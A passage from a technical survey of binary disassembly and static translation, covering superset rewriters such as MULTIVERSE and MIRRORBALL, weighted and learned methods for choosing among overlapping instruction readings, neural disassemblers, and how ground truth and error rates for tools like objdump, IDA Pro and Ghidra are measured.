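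The argument also assumes a correct decoder and a correct description of what each instruction does. Paleari and colleagues found mistakes in all eight decoders they tested, so a correct decoder can't be taken for granted. Huang and colleagues rely on the decoder and instruction descriptions in QEMU, a widely used emulator. *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics*, which describes a similar translator called Elevator, reports comparing Elevator's version of each instruction with a real x86 processor on more than 100,000 inputs.

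Calls to outside libraries need separate treatment because a program may give a library the address of one of its own functions, such as a comparison function for sorting. The library would then call the old address, where the bytes are no longer executable. In Elevator, this causes a processor error, and an error handler looks up the new address and continues from there. Huang and colleagues' system has a list of library functions known to take such addresses, including the standard sorting function, and passes them the address of a small piece of connecting code that leads to the translated function. It uses an error handler, as Elevator does, only when it has not identified an argument as a function's address.

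### The first rewriter

Bauman and colleagues' tool, MULTIVERSE, rewrites 32-bit x86 Linux programs. It decodes from offset 0 until it reaches an invalid instruction or the end of the code, then starts again from offset 1, and so on. Whenever it reaches an offset it has already decoded, it adds a jump to the existing copy and moves on to the next starting offset.

This saves a lot of space because misaligned readings soon rejoin the real instructions. Miller, Kwon and colleagues examined 2,064 programs in *Probabilistic Disassembly* and found that 99.992% of misaligned sequences rejoined them within four instructions.

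MULTIVERSE rewrote all 12 programs in SPECint 2006, a standard benchmark suite that includes a compiler, a chess program and a video encoder. The rewritten programs produced the same output as the originals. Bauman and colleagues also rewrote 126 other programs and 77 libraries, including a web browser and a web server, and all worked as expected.

The new code was four to five times as large as the old. The table, which has a four-byte entry for every byte of the original code, took up another four times the original size. The benchmark programs took 60% longer to run on average when MULTIVERSE also rewrote their libraries.

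Handling returns took some of that time. A program can read its own return address to find nearby data, so MULTIVERSE keeps the old address on the stack and looks up the new one at every return. Leaving the libraries unchanged reduced the slowdown to 34%, but Bauman and colleagues then had to list the library functions that call back into the program. The slowdown fell to 8% when they also assumed that programs find their own address only through a standard compiler routine. Each shortcut can break programs that do not meet its assumptions.

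The prototype did much worse in an independent test. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of x86-64 Binary Rewriters* (Schulte, Brown and Folts, 2022) tested ten tools on 3,344 versions of 64-bit Linux programs. MULTIVERSE produced an executable for 26% of them, and only 11% passed a trivial test such as printing a help message. Ddisasm, the tool described in *Datalog Disassembly*, passed for 86%, although it relies partly on heuristics and so has no comparable guarantee. However, its developers had been able to fix some failures during the study.

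MULTIVERSE worked only on programs built with the older compilers in Ubuntu 16.04. This suggests that most of its failures came from unfinished engineering, since its completeness argument does not depend on the compiler. That argument covers only finding instructions, and a rewritten program must also load, call libraries and handle errors correctly.

### MIRRORBALL

A program rewritten by MULTIVERSE still needs an x86 processor. Huang and colleagues' system, MIRRORBALL, instead translates 64-bit x86 programs into the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. The standard LLVM compiler can then produce machine code for x86-64 or for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set.

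MIRRORBALL starts a block at every offset and decodes until it reaches a jump, call or return. It translates each valid block into a small function in LLVM's intermediate representation and models the processor's registers as variables in memory. Direct jumps go straight to the corresponding function, while indirect jumps, indirect calls and returns find their target through the lookup table.

MIRRORBALL joins some blocks into larger functions to make the output faster, using the symbol table to guess which blocks belong together. A wrong guess can only make the output slower or larger, because every block remains available through the lookup table. Stripped programs have few symbols, so their translations would probably run more slowly.

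MIRRORBALL translated all 12 SPECint 2006 programs for both processors. Each translation completed its full reference workload with the correct output. The table shows the overhead for five of the programs and the suite average, as multiples of the ordinary compiled version.

| Program | Basic blocks, x86-64 | File size, x86-64 | Running time, x86-64 | Running time, AArch64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
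| mcf | 65.4× | 491.7× | 1.89× | 3.18× |
| bzip2 | 155.4× | 169.0× | 3.25× | 8.99× |
| gcc | 31.8× | 52.8× | 4.41× | 35.80× |
| omnetpp | 19.3× | 29.7× | 2.25× | 47.41× |
| xalancbmk | 69.5× | 9.3× | 2.55× | 5.06× |
| Average of all 12 | 49.6× | 73.5× | 3.74× | 12.33× |

The number of blocks grows so much because a real block of 20 bytes can produce up to 20 overlapping ones. For gcc, about 102,000 blocks became 3.2 million. The file for mcf, a very small program, grew from 0.06 to 29.5 MiB.

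Table lookups explain only part of the lost time. The programs mcf and libquantum made no lookups during the test, yet libquantum took more than five times as long as normal. Huang and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to keeping registers in memory, which prevents the compiler from optimising across blocks. Representing registers better might therefore save much of the time without giving up any readings.

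The AArch64 average depends heavily on three programs, gcc, omnetpp and xalancbmk. Their translations were too large for LLVM to compile easily as single units, so Huang and colleagues split them and lost some optimisations. On average, the other nine programs took 6.64 times as long as normal. Omnetpp, which calls outside libraries especially often, went from about six minutes to more than four and a half hours.

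Huang and colleagues call their findings a "deliberate negative result" and do not recommend the current system for practical use. Translators that work while a program runs are much faster, and they avoid the disassembly problem by following the program to each new address. In Elevator's tests on the same benchmark suite, programs run with one such translator, Box64, were only 1.58 times slower than native AArch64 versions. MIRRORBALL's advantage is that it produces a fixed program that runs without a translator, so the owner can test exactly the code that will run. Huang and colleagues offer their measurements as a baseline for methods that keep fewer readings.

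The prototype does not support:

- self-modifying code or other code generated at run time, which no fully static translator can handle
- programs with several threads
- C++ exceptions that require unwinding the stack
- programs for processors other than x86-64
- some calls to outside functions that return large structures

Only the restriction on code generated at run time is permanent. Removing the others would take more engineering, and Huang and colleagues claim success only on the SPECint programs.

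Elevator's results help separate the code growth caused by keeping every reading from the growth caused by translation. Its AArch64 code was about 53 times as large as natively compiled code, and its developers attribute this to three factors. Translating an ordinary x86 instruction took about seven AArch64 instructions. There were 3.71 valid readings for each real instruction. False readings also tended to be more complicated, which roughly doubled the average size of a translation. The last two factors come from keeping every reading, and together they made the code about 7.5 times as large. The false readings take up space but never run, so they contribute little to Elevator's slowdown of 4.88 times.

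### Faithful but hard to read

A known instruction set is enough to translate a program faithfully if library calls are handled correctly and the program does not generate new code. This fits Engel and colleagues' proof that a tool can always produce a listing that behaves like the original. A translator can leave the choice between readings until the program runs, when each jump selects the right one, but someone reading the listing needs to know the right one in advance.

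Miller and colleagues show the difference in a library from Ubuntu. A function starts at address 0xBBF90, right after 30 bytes of data. Objdump misses the function's first instruction because it joins the last data byte to the first two bytes of the function. IDA Pro misses the whole function because nothing calls it directly. The superset includes the correct first instruction, which loads a 64-bit value into rax. It also includes a 32-bit load that starts one byte later and an addition that starts one byte after that, but it doesn't mark which of the three is real.

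With 3.71 valid readings for each real instruction, about 73% of the readings in a superset listing are false. Miller and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 85% on SPEC programs, though they may have calculated it differently. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) reports a rate of 99.5% for superset disassembly of one packed program, mostly because of its packed data.

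The control-flow graph is even less informative. In MIRRORBALL's graph, every return and indirect jump can lead to any valid block, which for gcc means about 3.2 million destinations. An analyst checking whether one module can call a sensitive function would almost always find a path, even if the program could never take it. An ordinary disassembler might miss the real path, but its much smaller graph lets the analyst rule some paths out.

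The rewritten program is no easier to analyse than the original, since its jumps now also pass through a table. *Datalog Disassembly* points out that rewriting such a program again would add another layer of lookups, whereas ordinary assembly code can be changed several times without adding lookups. Later methods remove unlikely readings from the superset, which makes the result smaller and easier to read but can remove a real instruction.

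## Choosing among readings with rules, weights and neural networks

To turn a superset into a readable listing, a tool has to choose between overlapping candidates. In 2013, Wartell and colleagues used a table of how likely each opcode was to follow another and discarded unlikely sequences. Later tools draw on more kinds of evidence and differ mainly in how they combine it.

### How often data looks like code

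Miller and colleagues published probabilistic disassembly in 2019. They calculated how often data would resemble code by accident, using three patterns: two short jumps to the same place, a short jump to the instruction right after another short jump, and an instruction that sets a register that a later instruction uses. A short jump stores its distance in one byte, so a random byte has a 1 in 256 chance of hitting a given target. When several patterns appear along one path, the method multiplies their probabilities, so its estimate of the chance that the bytes are data quickly becomes very small.

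The method missed no real instructions in the SPECint 2006 programs but had a false-positive rate of 6.8%. Priyadarshan, Nguyen and Sekar (2023), in *Accurate Disassembly of Complex Binaries Without Use of Compiler Metadata*, trace many of its errors to two assumptions. One is that random bytes have a 1 in 16 chance of showing the register pattern, when the true figure is above 1 in 2. After finding three pairs with this pattern, the method would therefore put the chance that the bytes are data at 1 in 4,096, when the correct figure is more than 1 in 8.

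The method also assumed that all byte values are equally common in data, but about 30% of data bytes are zeros. This matters for long jumps, which store a four-byte distance. A forward jump lands within the next 16 MB only if the highest of those bytes is zero. A uniformly random byte is zero once in 256 times, but a byte of real data is zero about 77 times as often.

Priyadarshan and colleagues' tool, DASSA, uses corrected probabilities to recognise code and separate checks to recognise data. Working code should not use a register as an address before giving it a value, and should follow the platform's conventions for calling functions. Bytes that break these rules are probably data. The checks wrongly rejected at most 0.02% of real code. They also help identify functions that never return. If the bytes after a call look like the start of an independent function, DASSA concludes that the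 call doesn't return. On the SPEC 2006 programs, the statistical part alone had a false-positive rate of 0.14% and missed 0.003% of the real instructions.

### Removing impossible readings

Ddisasm, the tool from *Datalog Disassembly*, expresses its evidence as rules in Datalog. In this language, a programmer states facts and rules, and an engine derives everything that follows from them. One of Ddisasm's rules marks an instruction as invalid if it continues to, jumps to or calls an invalid location.

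In the eight-byte program from the previous section, which starts at address 0x6000, this rule removes two false instructions. The conditional jump at offset 1 could lead to 0x5FEB, before the program begins, and the call at offset 2 also leads outside the program. The four real instructions remain, along with a false one at offset 4 that overlaps two of them.

Ddisasm then groups instructions into blocks and gives each block points. It adds points for a call to the block and subtracts them for an unlikely instruction pattern. Blocks of data compete in the same way, gaining points when, for example, an instruction reads from their address or their bytes look like text.

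Grouping instructions and data bytes into larger candidates greatly reduces the number of choices. *Disassembly as Weighted Interval Scheduling with Learned Weights* (Flores-Montoya, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a C library with 1.1 MB of code. Treating every instruction and data byte separately would give about two million candidates and five million overlaps. With grouping, an extended version of Ddisasm produced about 101,000 candidates and 5,430 overlaps.

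In one collection of x86 programs, this smaller set omitted 22 of about 180 million real instructions.

### Finding the best set of blocks

The original Ddisasm resolved overlaps one pair of blocks at a time. Flores-Montoya and colleagues instead consider all the overlaps together by treating disassembly as weighted interval scheduling. The usual version of this problem is to choose the most valuable set of non-overlapping jobs from a list in which each job has a start time, an end time and a value. Here the jobs are blocks, the times are addresses, and the values are the blocks' weights.

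The method sorts the candidates by end address and numbers them *b*₁ to *b*ₙ. Let *W*(*b*ᵢ) be the weight of candidate *i*, and let Pred(*i*) be the number of the last candidate that ends at or before the start of *b*ᵢ, or 0 if there is none. The greatest total weight available from the first *i* candidates is then

opt[*i*] = max(*W*(*b*ᵢ) + opt[Pred(*i*)], opt[*i* − 1])

with opt[0] = 0. The first option takes candidate *i* together with the best choice among the candidates that end before it starts. The second leaves it out.

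Take the five bytes B8 01 C3 90 90 again. Suppose another instruction reads the first two bytes as data and a call targets offset 2. The weights below are made up to reflect this evidence.

| *i* | Candidate | Offsets | Weight | Pred(*i*) | Total if taken | Total if left out | opt[*i*] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two data bytes | 0–1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | add ebx, eax | 1–2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
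| 3 | ret | 2 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | mov eax, 0x9090C301 | 0–4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | nop; nop | 3–4 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

The method recovers the choice by working backwards from the last row. Taking the nops gave the larger total, so it keeps them and moves to their predecessor, candidate 3, which is the return. It keeps the return and moves to candidate 1, the two data bytes, which it also keeps. The result is two bytes of data, a return and two nops, with a total weight of 11.

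A simpler method that always took the heaviest remaining candidate would choose the mov, which rules out everything else and gives a total of only 8. But if nothing read the first two bytes or called offset 2, the weights of the data and the return might fall to 0 and 1, and the mov would win under either method.

The scheduling method always finds the set of blocks with the greatest weight, but that set is the correct disassembly only if the weights are good enough. The method also assumes that real blocks never overlap. Glibc's optional lock prefix breaks this assumption, so Flores-Montoya and colleagues handle such prefixes as a special case.

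Intervals also can't express a rule such as "if this block is code, the block it calls must be code too". *D-ARM*, a 2023 tool for ARM by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, includes such dependencies. The resulting problem is NP-hard, so the tool computes an approximate answer. Ye, Zhang and colleagues reported precision and recall of about 99.8% on Android libraries, but Flores-Montoya and colleagues measured 97.1% and 92.4% with the public version on the same libraries. Ddisasm with interval scheduling scored above 99.99% on both measures.

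### Learning the weights

Ddisasm's developers had adjusted its weights by hand for more than four years. Flores-Montoya and colleagues found a way to calculate them from programs whose correct disassembly is known. In each program, the correct set of blocks should outweigh every incorrect set, and each such comparison is a linear inequality in the weights.

In the five-byte example, suppose a block earns *s* points per byte, *d* points if an instruction reads it as data, and *c* points if something calls it. The correct set earns 5*s* + *d* + *c* and the mov earns 5*s*, so the weights must satisfy *d* + *c* > 0. A standard solver then looks for weights that satisfy all the inequalities or come as close as possible.

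The researchers used 1,895 programs, which produced 86,564 inequalities, and the solver satisfied all but 301 of them. No set of weights could satisfy them all, which suggests that some mistakes need new or better rules. The solver gave a weight of zero to 46 of the 95 rules. One of these rules rewarded blocks that other blocks jump to. The similar rule for calls kept its weight, probably because data produces false short jumps much more often than false calls.

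The table shows the share of programs that each tool disassembled perfectly, with no missing or false instructions.

| Programs | Ddisasm with scheduling and learned weights | Older Ddisasm | IDA Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, 32-bit and 64-bit | 92.8% | 94.9% | 69.1% |
| 32-bit ARM | 51.3% | 28.4% | 11.5% |
| 32-bit ARM, Thumb | 37.3% | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| 64-bit ARM | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.0% |

The new method helped most on 32-bit ARM, where data often lies among the instructions, and did slightly worse than the older version on x86. Its recall on Thumb programs was 99.97%, yet it made at least one mistake in most of them. The 32-bit ARM programs average about 35,000 instructions, so at that recall it would miss about 11 per program.

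The learned weights seem to carry over well to programs from another source. On about 85,000 Windows programs that the researchers had not used for training, they gave a perfect result for 89.8%, compared with 90.5% for the hand-tuned weights.

A disassembler's ranking can depend on the information available to it. Ddisasm was more accurate than DASSA in these tests, but Priyadarshan and colleagues had found the opposite. They had removed the exception records from their test programs, and Ddisasm uses those records to find places to start decoding.

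### What neural networks read and predict

The methods so far rely on evidence that people thought to look for, whereas a neural network can learn patterns directly from programs whose correct disassembly is known. In 2021, Pei, Guan and colleagues published XDA, a neural network that takes raw bytes as input. They first trained it to predict hidden bytes from the rest, then trained it on labelled programs to mark which bytes begin an instruction or a function.

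During the first stage, XDA can learn that a function that subtracts from the stack pointer at its start usually adds to it at its end. Compilers regularly produce this pairing, although the instruction set doesn't require it. Such regularities can help a tool recognise a function that nothing else in the program refers to.

XDA has about 87 million adjustable parameters and is slow. In *DEEPDI* (2022), Yu, Qu and colleagues measured its speed at 140 bytes per second on an ordinary processor, at which rate 4 MB of code would take about eight hours. Their own tool, DeepDi, processed 146 KB per second and would finish the same code in less than half a minute. On a graphics processor, XDA processed 47 KB per second and DeepDi 24.5 MB per second.

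DeepDi reads a graph of candidate instructions instead of raw bytes. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the bytes 83 FA 5C 75 02 FF 03 8B 0B start with a three-byte comparison, followed by a conditional jump at offset 3. Other candidates start inside the comparison, at offsets 1 and 2. The graph connects the comparison to the jump, and the jump to the two candidates that can run after it, at offsets 5 and 7. A different kind of connection links candidates that overlap. The network passes information along these connections and estimates whether each candidate is a real instruction. It ignores constants and displacements, since these can take almost any value.

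Yu and colleagues tested DeepDi on an older collection of compiled programs, the SPEC 2006 and 2017 benchmarks, and Windows programs built with LLVM. They describe its accuracy as comparable or superior to that of five other tools, but Flores-Montoya and colleagues point out that Ddisasm scored higher in that evaluation. In results from 2021 and 2022, XDA and DeepDi both scored close to 100% on ordinary programs. DASSA and D-ARM later outperformed XDA in their developers' own tests.

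*Disa*, from 2025, also starts from candidate instructions but doesn't require its developers to define a graph. It uses attention, a mechanism that lets a network learn which other candidates matter when it evaluates a particular one. Three separately trained networks find function starts, real instructions, and instructions that access the edge of a block of memory. The third network addresses the main weakness of BPA, the method that traces pointers from one memory block to another. It raised BPA's precision in finding the blocks by 18.5% and its recall by 11.6%. As a result, BPA reported 4.4% fewer possible targets per indirect call on average. Disa's gains in finding function starts were largest on obfuscated programs.

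Learned patterns don't guarantee a correct answer. In the earlier example of an unused C3 byte that could be an empty function or a constant, a network can at best indicate which is more common. Its accuracy also depends on how closely a program resembles the training programs. When Yu and colleagues trained DeepDi on one collection and tested it on Windows programs from a different compiler, its precision and recall for instructions were at least 97.1%. That is good for unfamiliar programs, but a recall of 97.1% would still mean missing about 1,000 instructions in a program of 35,000. Other networks have done worse. Priyadarshan and colleagues cite one for finding functions whose accuracy fell from over 90% to 60% on a second collection because of an unnoticed bias in its training data.

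### Listings that no program could follow

A network that judges each candidate separately can accept one instruction and reject the one that must come next. *Tady* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that such errors were widespread in the output of earlier neural disassemblers.

They detect these errors using post-dominance, a relation between instructions in a control-flow graph. Instruction B post-dominates instruction A if every path from A to the end of the program passes through B. In the five-byte example, the addition at offset 1 always leads to the nops at offsets 3 and 4, in that order, so both post-dominate it. A listing that includes the addition but omits either nop must be wrong. After a conditional jump, neither branch is certain to run, but the instruction where the two branches meet again post-dominates the jump.

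Linking each candidate to its nearest post-dominator produces a tree. The addition is a child of the first nop, which is a child of the second. A consistent listing can include a candidate only if it also includes everything above it in the tree.

Qin and colleagues' disassembler, Tady, combines an improved network with a repair step that prunes this tree using dynamic programming. Suppose the network scores the addition +3, the first nop −1 and the second nop +2, where positive scores favour code. Judging each instruction separately would keep the addition and the second nop but drop the first nop, which is impossible. Keeping all three gives +4 and keeping only the second nop gives +2, so the best consistent choice is to keep all three. If the first nop scored −4 instead, the best choice would be to remove it and the addition.

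Tady's output was almost free of such violations, and its accuracy on individual instructions stayed about the same. A consistent listing can still be wrong. In the five-byte example, the mov at offset 0 is as consistent as the return at offset 2.

### Learning from rules instead of labelled programs

Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Disassembly*, use rules during training itself. Their tool, NSDA, needs no programs with known answers. It starts with Ghidra's division of a program into code, data and unknown regions, and splits the unknown regions wherever a jump, call or return seems to occur. A small network receives nine measurements of each block, such as its share of zero bytes and its number of calls, and gives the block a score from 0 (data) to 1 (code). The scores should satisfy eight rules:

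1. A block that Ghidra marked as code is code.
2. A block that Ghidra marked as data is not code.
3. A block that ends in a conditional jump after a comparison is code.
4. A block with a conditional jump but no comparison before it is not code.
5. A block with more than 50% zero bytes is not code.
6. A block with a long run of printable characters is not code.
7. A block that fails to decode is not code.
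8. If a block of code calls another block, that block is code too.

Real programs break some of these rules, so NSDA allows a rule to be partly satisfied. For "if *u* then *v*", the degree of satisfaction is 1 − *u* + *uv*. Suppose a block with a score of 0.9 calls one with a score of 0.2. Rule 8 is then satisfied to a degree of 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28. Raising the second block's score to 0.8 increases the degree to 0.82. Training adjusts the network to satisfy all eight rules as well as possible across the whole program.

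NSDA trains a new network for each program, usually in less than a minute. It returns any newly found code to Ghidra, which follows the jumps and calls in that code. NSDA repeats this process up to five times. In an ARM version of the small program base64, Ghidra had missed three of the ten branches of a jump table. The network recognised the three blocks as code, and Ghidra could then recover the whole table.

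Xiao and colleagues tested NSDA on standard Linux utilities, the OpenSSL encryption library, and three sets of industrial controller programs, which are often stored in undocumented file formats. The table gives F1 scores for identifying code bytes. Loadstar is a neural tool whose developers trained it partly on the controller programs.

| Programs | Ghidra | NSDA | Loadstar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux utilities, ARM, GCC | 97.7% | 99.7% | 94.4% |
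| Linux utilities, MIPS, GCC | 92.4% | 98.9% | not supported |
| OpenSSL, x86-64 | 93.6% | 97.3% | not supported |
| Controller set 1 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Controller set 2 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Controller set 3 | 73.6% | 93.6% | 96.8% |

The largest gain, on the third controller set, was 20 percentage points, or 27% relative to Ghidra's score. Loadstar did better on all three controller sets, though Xiao and colleagues note that its developers didn't say which programs they had kept out of training. Its low score on the Linux utilities came after further training on controller programs, even though its original training had included those utilities.

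When Xiao and colleagues removed the network and applied the eight rules directly, the scores were almost the same as Ghidra's. The network therefore contributed most of the improvement. Ghidra's labels give the network examples of what code looks like in that program, so it can search the unknown regions for similar blocks.

This also makes NSDA vulnerable to Ghidra's mistakes. Removing the two rules based on Ghidra's labels improved the results in a test on ten programs from the third controller set, but slowed learning considerably on the other programs. Someone with a file in an unfamiliar format would not know in advance whether to trust those labels. Finding more code can also mean mistaking more data for code. On OpenSSL, NSDA raised recall from 88.8% to 99.7%, but precision fell from 98.9% to 95.0%.

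## Measured error rates on ordinary binaries

A disassembler's measured error rate is only as reliable as the ground truth its output is compared against. Researchers get that ground truth mainly from compilers, debugging information, or watching a program run, and they have no agreed standard. *Ground Truth for Binary Disassembly is Not Easy*, by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, reports that most choose a method out of habit or preference, regardless of its properties.

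### Where the correct answers come from

The compiler is the most direct source of correct instruction locations. For *SoK*, Pang, Yu and colleagues modified GCC, LLVM and the GNU assembler to record where they put each instruction, and modified a linker to merge these records for the finished program. The records include only what the developers thought to record, and Wijayadi and colleagues found that they omitted the procedure linkage table (PLT), the short code fragments through which a program calls outside libraries. The developers confirmed the omission.

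In *On the Generation of Disassembly Ground Truth and the Evaluation of Disassemblers*, Li, Woo and Jia had each compiler save its assembly code rather than changing the compiler. The GNU assembler then turned that code into a listing of each instruction's size and its offset within its function. Adding the function's address from the symbol table to the offset gives the instruction's address in the program.

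The listing often doesn't match the program. Clang has its own assembler, and without optimisation it often writes a five-byte jump where the GNU assembler would write a two-byte one. Every later instruction in the function is then three bytes away from where the listing puts it. Li, Woo and Jia therefore find the first mismatch in each function, copy the program's actual bytes into the assembly code, make a new listing, and repeat until everything matches. A final check of the results exposed two bugs in the GNU assembler.

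Ground truth can also make a disassembler look more accurate than it is by leaving out code that is hard to disassemble. The listings cover functions in a program's own source code but omit library code that the linker copies in. Some programs built with Intel's compiler had data among the instructions of such library functions. Linear sweep still got a perfect score on these programs because its mistakes in the library functions weren't counted.

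Debugging information connects lines of source code to addresses, usually to the first instruction of each statement. To score disassemblers on Windows programs, Pang and colleagues started from those addresses and found the remaining instructions by recursive descent, without following computed jumps. Visual Studio's debugging information also labelled some hand-coded bytes as code, and the researchers had to remove these themselves. Their method relied partly on a disassembler for the correct answers, and some earlier researchers relied on one much more. In 2011, Wartell and colleagues took their correct answers from IDA Pro and had to look for its mistakes by hand.

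Execution traces, which Wijayadi and colleagues collect with a tool called TraceBin, avoid this circularity. To keep traces small, TraceBin stores each distinct instruction only once. The gcc program in the SPEC 2006 benchmarks executes about 91 billion instructions per input, but only about 690,000 of them are distinct. TraceBin also processes a block of instructions only the first time the block runs. The graphics program blender took 173 seconds to run normally, 233 seconds with this method, and more than 11 hours when the researchers recorded every instruction separately.

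A trace can only expose errors in code that ran. The standard SPEC workloads covered 47.5% of the benchmarks' source code on average, from 88% for mcf down to 9.1% for the image program imagick. Traces also can't measure precision, because an instruction wrongly decoded from data never runs, so it never conflicts with the trace.

### Was the problem exaggerated?

In 2016, experts still disagreed about how hard ordinary programs were to disassemble. Some papers treated the problem as solved, while others described difficult cases as rampant. Andriesse, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Disassembly on Full-Scale x86/x64 Binaries*, tried to settle the question by running nine disassemblers on 981 binaries. The binaries were compiled with GCC, Clang and Visual Studio, with and without optimisation, and included library code with handwritten assembly but no obfuscated programs.

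For Linux programs, researchers at VUSec, a group in Amsterdam, extracted facts about the source code with an addition to LLVM and used debugging information to match these facts to addresses. They then identified most of the instructions with a cautious linear sweep and analysed the remaining bytes by hand. VUSec published the resulting ground truth but not the tools that produced it, so other researchers could not easily extend it to new programs.

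Instruction accuracy was often close to 100%, even for linear sweep. *DSV* (An, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2022) reports that some linear sweep tools made no mistakes on the SPEC 2006 benchmarks compiled with GCC and Clang. Finding where functions start was much harder.

Andriesse and colleagues then compared these results with 30 papers from six leading security venues. Researchers in those papers worried a great deal about data in code and overlapping instructions, which were very rare in the test programs. Andriesse's team called this view "overly pessimistic" and thought it had led people to underestimate what tools could do with binaries. Function boundary errors were far more common, but the same papers seldom explained what their tools would do when one occurred.

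Pang and colleagues replied in 2021 that the earlier study had unintentionally overstated the accuracy of linear sweep because it had not considered many programs with data in code. Their own 3,788 binaries included 295 places where a programmer had written bytes directly into the code, concentrated in 18 binaries built from three programs. Objdump's precision was 85.35% on OpenSSL, whose assembly files contain a lot of data.

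A few such programs hardly change objdump's average precision, which on Linux was between 99.90% and 99.98% at every optimisation level. This supports the 2016 finding for typical Linux programs. But OpenSSL is among the most widely used security libraries, and objdump's good results on other programs are little help to someone who wants to analyse or harden it.

The operating system makes a larger difference. Objdump's average precision on Windows programs was between 97.6% and 99.0%. Li, Woo and Jia also found that linear sweep matched their ground truth perfectly on Linux but made many errors on Windows, where Visual Studio had put data at the end of some functions.

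### Results for each tool

The test programs in *SoK* ranged from small utilities to the MySQL database server. Pang and colleagues compiled them with three compilers at several optimisation levels, for 32-bit and 64-bit processors, which gave 3,328 Linux binaries and 460 Windows ones. Besides the open-source tools, they tested IDA Pro and Binary Ninja. They marked the address of each program's main function so that every recursive tool could find it. Real stripped binaries lack this mark, so the recursive tools had a slight advantage.

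The table shows how well the tools recovered instructions from Linux programs at the common optimisation level O2. A tool's lowest precision and lowest recall may come from different binaries.

| Tool | Average precision | Lowest precision | Average recall | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objdump | 99.94% | 84.76% | 99.94% | 99.56% |
| angr, with linear sweep | 99.99% | 99.79% | 99.98% | 99.23% |
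| IDA Pro | 99.99% | 99.76% | 99.95% | 98.15% |
| Binary Ninja | 99.99% | 99.50% | 98.79% | 72.01% |
| Ghidra, with exception records | 99.99% | 99.68% | 94.90% | 51.31% |
| Dyninst | 99.99% | 99.46% | 92.45% | 4.15% |
| angr, without linear sweep | 99.99% | 99.89% | 87.75% | 48.75% |
| Ghidra, without exception records | 99.99% | 99.64% | 80.65% | 2.06% |
| radare2 | 99.99% | 99.29% | 78.80% | 8.55% |
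| BAP | 99.98% | 99.70% | 66.88% | 9.81% |

Objdump found almost all the real instructions but listed false ones wherever it ran into data. Its lowest precision on any Linux binary was 84.30%, in a program optimised for size. The recursive tools rarely listed a false instruction, but radare2 and BAP missed more than a fifth of the real ones on average. Several tools failed almost completely on their worst binary. Dyninst, for example, recovered 92% of instructions on average but only about 4% in one program.

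Compiler settings can also change a tool's ranking. IDA Pro recovered 99.95% of instructions at O2 but only 94.6% when the compiler optimised for size, and as little as 57% in one binary. On Windows, recursive tools usually had precision above 99%, but radare2's fell to 43% in its worst case at O2.

Recursive tools rely heavily on heuristics. Without them, the tools missed 49.35% of the code on average, and radare2 found only 3% to 12%, depending on the settings. Restoring the search for typical function openings in angr and Dyninst raised recall by about 32 percentage points on average. Reliable information such as exception records can replace some of this guesswork. With the heuristics off, Ghidra found 92% of the instructions in Linux programs compiled at O2 when it could use these records and 70% when it could not.

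The same heuristics produce many of the false instructions. The next table divides each tool's false instructions by cause.

| Tool | Wrong function starts | Calls that never return | Wrong jump tables | Padding and data | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| objdump | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Dyninst | 36.2% | 39.9% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Ghidra, with exception records | 18.2% | 65.4% | 3.0% | 0% | 13.4% |
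| angr, with linear sweep | 76.3% | 2.9% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |
| BAP | 89.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 10.2% |
| radare2 | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

For each of angr, BAP and radare2, most false instructions began with a byte pattern that resembled the start of a function. That majority is a share of each tool's own errors, so it doesn't show which tool made the most errors.

Objdump missed a real instruction only when it decoded a false one that overlapped it. Recursive disassemblers mostly missed whole functions, but they also missed some code reached through jump tables they had not resolved.

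Knowing every function start would help, but it wouldn't prevent all disassembly errors. Li, Woo and Jia supplied the function starts by giving four tools programs that still had their symbols. On 64-bit Linux programs, recall was 98% for ROSE, an open-source analysis framework, 93% for Ghidra, 84% for radare2 and 80% for BAP. Radare2's score partly reflects crashes on some large programs, which the researchers counted as empty output.

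Different tools usually make different mistakes. In Pang and colleagues' tests, 92% of the false instructions appeared in only one tool's output, and 83% of the missed instructions were missed by only one tool. Comparing two tools' listings would therefore reveal many errors, but it wouldn't show which listing is right or reveal instructions that both tools missed.

### Right place, wrong instruction

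A disassembler can find the right address and still print the wrong instruction there. DSV, a tool built by An and colleagues, can detect such errors without source code. It starts at a program's entry point and follows the possible paths, tracking what registers and memory might contain. At each instruction it reaches, it uses an assembler to turn the disassembler's text back into bytes and compares them with the bytes in the program.

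The bytes may differ even if the disassembler was right, because x86 often has several encodings for one operation. For example, objdump correctly reads 0F 1F 44 00 00 as a nop whose memory operand has a zero displacement. GCC assembles objdump's text into the four bytes 0F 1F 04 00, because a zero displacement isn't needed. DSV therefore disassembles the new bytes and accepts the result if the two instructions match once differences in notation are removed.

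An and colleagues tested eight disassemblers on the 102 programs of Coreutils, the standard Linux command-line utilities, and found at least one unsound result from every tool. They call a result sound if the listing gives the correct instruction at every address execution can reach, so a missing instruction also counts as an error.

Ghidra decoded 49 0F A3 C8 as an instruction that tests a bit in the register rax instead of r8. A score that only compares where instructions start would count this as correct. Dyninst evidently decoded the constant 0x3FFFFFFFFFFFFFFF correctly but printed it as 0x4611686018427387903, which is the decimal value with a hexadecimal prefix. Another program reading the listing would get a number too large for a 64-bit register.

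Disassemblers also missed some instructions. Radare2 labelled a call to the memory-allocation function malloc as data. The same program contains an instruction that subtracts one from the register r12d. Hopper treated its first byte as data and resumed decoding at the second. In the instruction's usual encoding, the remaining bytes subtract one from the stack pointer instead. BAP missed the code behind jump tables because it did not try to resolve them.

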